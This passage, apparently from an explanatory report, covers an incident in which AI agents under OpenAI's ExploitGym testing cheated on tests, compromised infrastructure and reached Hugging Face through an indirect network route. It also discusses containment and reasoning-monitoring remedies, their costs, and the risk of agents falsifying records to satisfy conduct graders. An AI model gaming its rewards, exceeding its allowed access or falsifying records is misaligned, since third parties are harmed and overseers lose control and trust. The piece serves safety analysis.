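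The conditions were also unusual. Many tasks may have been impossible, some agents had far larger budgets than any customer can buy, and the usual safeguards were off. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. But an evaluator who wants to measure a model's full abilities may not be able to use those safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few attempts in tens of thousands of runs, and one agent's discovery can spread quickly to others, as it did through the message board.

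Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make it less likely that the cause was specific to OpenAI, but they do not show that those models were trying to deceive a grader.

The case also qualifies the low value that Zheng and colleagues calculated for blocking the network, because an indirect network route let OpenAI's agents go from cheating on a test to attacking another company.

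### Remedies and their cost

On July 20, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. It required every workload in its container system to run in a micro virtual machine, a small virtual machine that isolates the workload from the host more strongly than a container does. At first it denied all outbound network access. It also blocked the package service and then removed it from the container system. By July 25, OpenAI had shut down the research model and stopped all training involving it.

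Removing the service was the most direct remedy because it took a large, unverified component out of the trusted computing base. The virtual machines address a different weakness and would not have closed the route through the service. OpenAI's permanent rules are meant to address both weaknesses. They bar high-risk workloads from both direct and "transitive" internet access (access through another system) and require two independent layers to enforce this. The rules still permit a cached web service for work that needs it. That exception deserves scrutiny because agents in a different workload had used OpenAI's web cache in May to write to Hugging Face.

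OpenAI now also requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tools. It calculates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Such a calculation is easier to get right in hindsight. The staff who received the June 27 alert also did not stop the run. The new procedure in effect makes the response fail closed, because it tells responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

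The incident disrupted OpenAI's research considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Many workloads involving cybersecurity or its next model, Astra, had also been waiting for stricter environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Outside experts estimated the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

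The delay and lost work cannot all be attributed to preventing a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had separate evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. It has not published how much of the delay came from each cause, or how much useful work agents lost when they could no longer install packages freely.

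Cotra argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that tighter isolation will not be enough. She calls an exclusive focus on it a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Everitt and colleagues had predicted the same about isolating the reward process. OpenAI is therefore also changing what it rewards, by introducing more graders that assess how an agent completed a task and give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

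A reward for stopping would give an agent with an impossible task an honest way to score points. But a grader that assesses an agent's conduct is close to the check that the ExploitGym agents wrongly expected. With such a check, an agent could actually gain by falsifying its records, so the records will need the same protection as the tests and the score.
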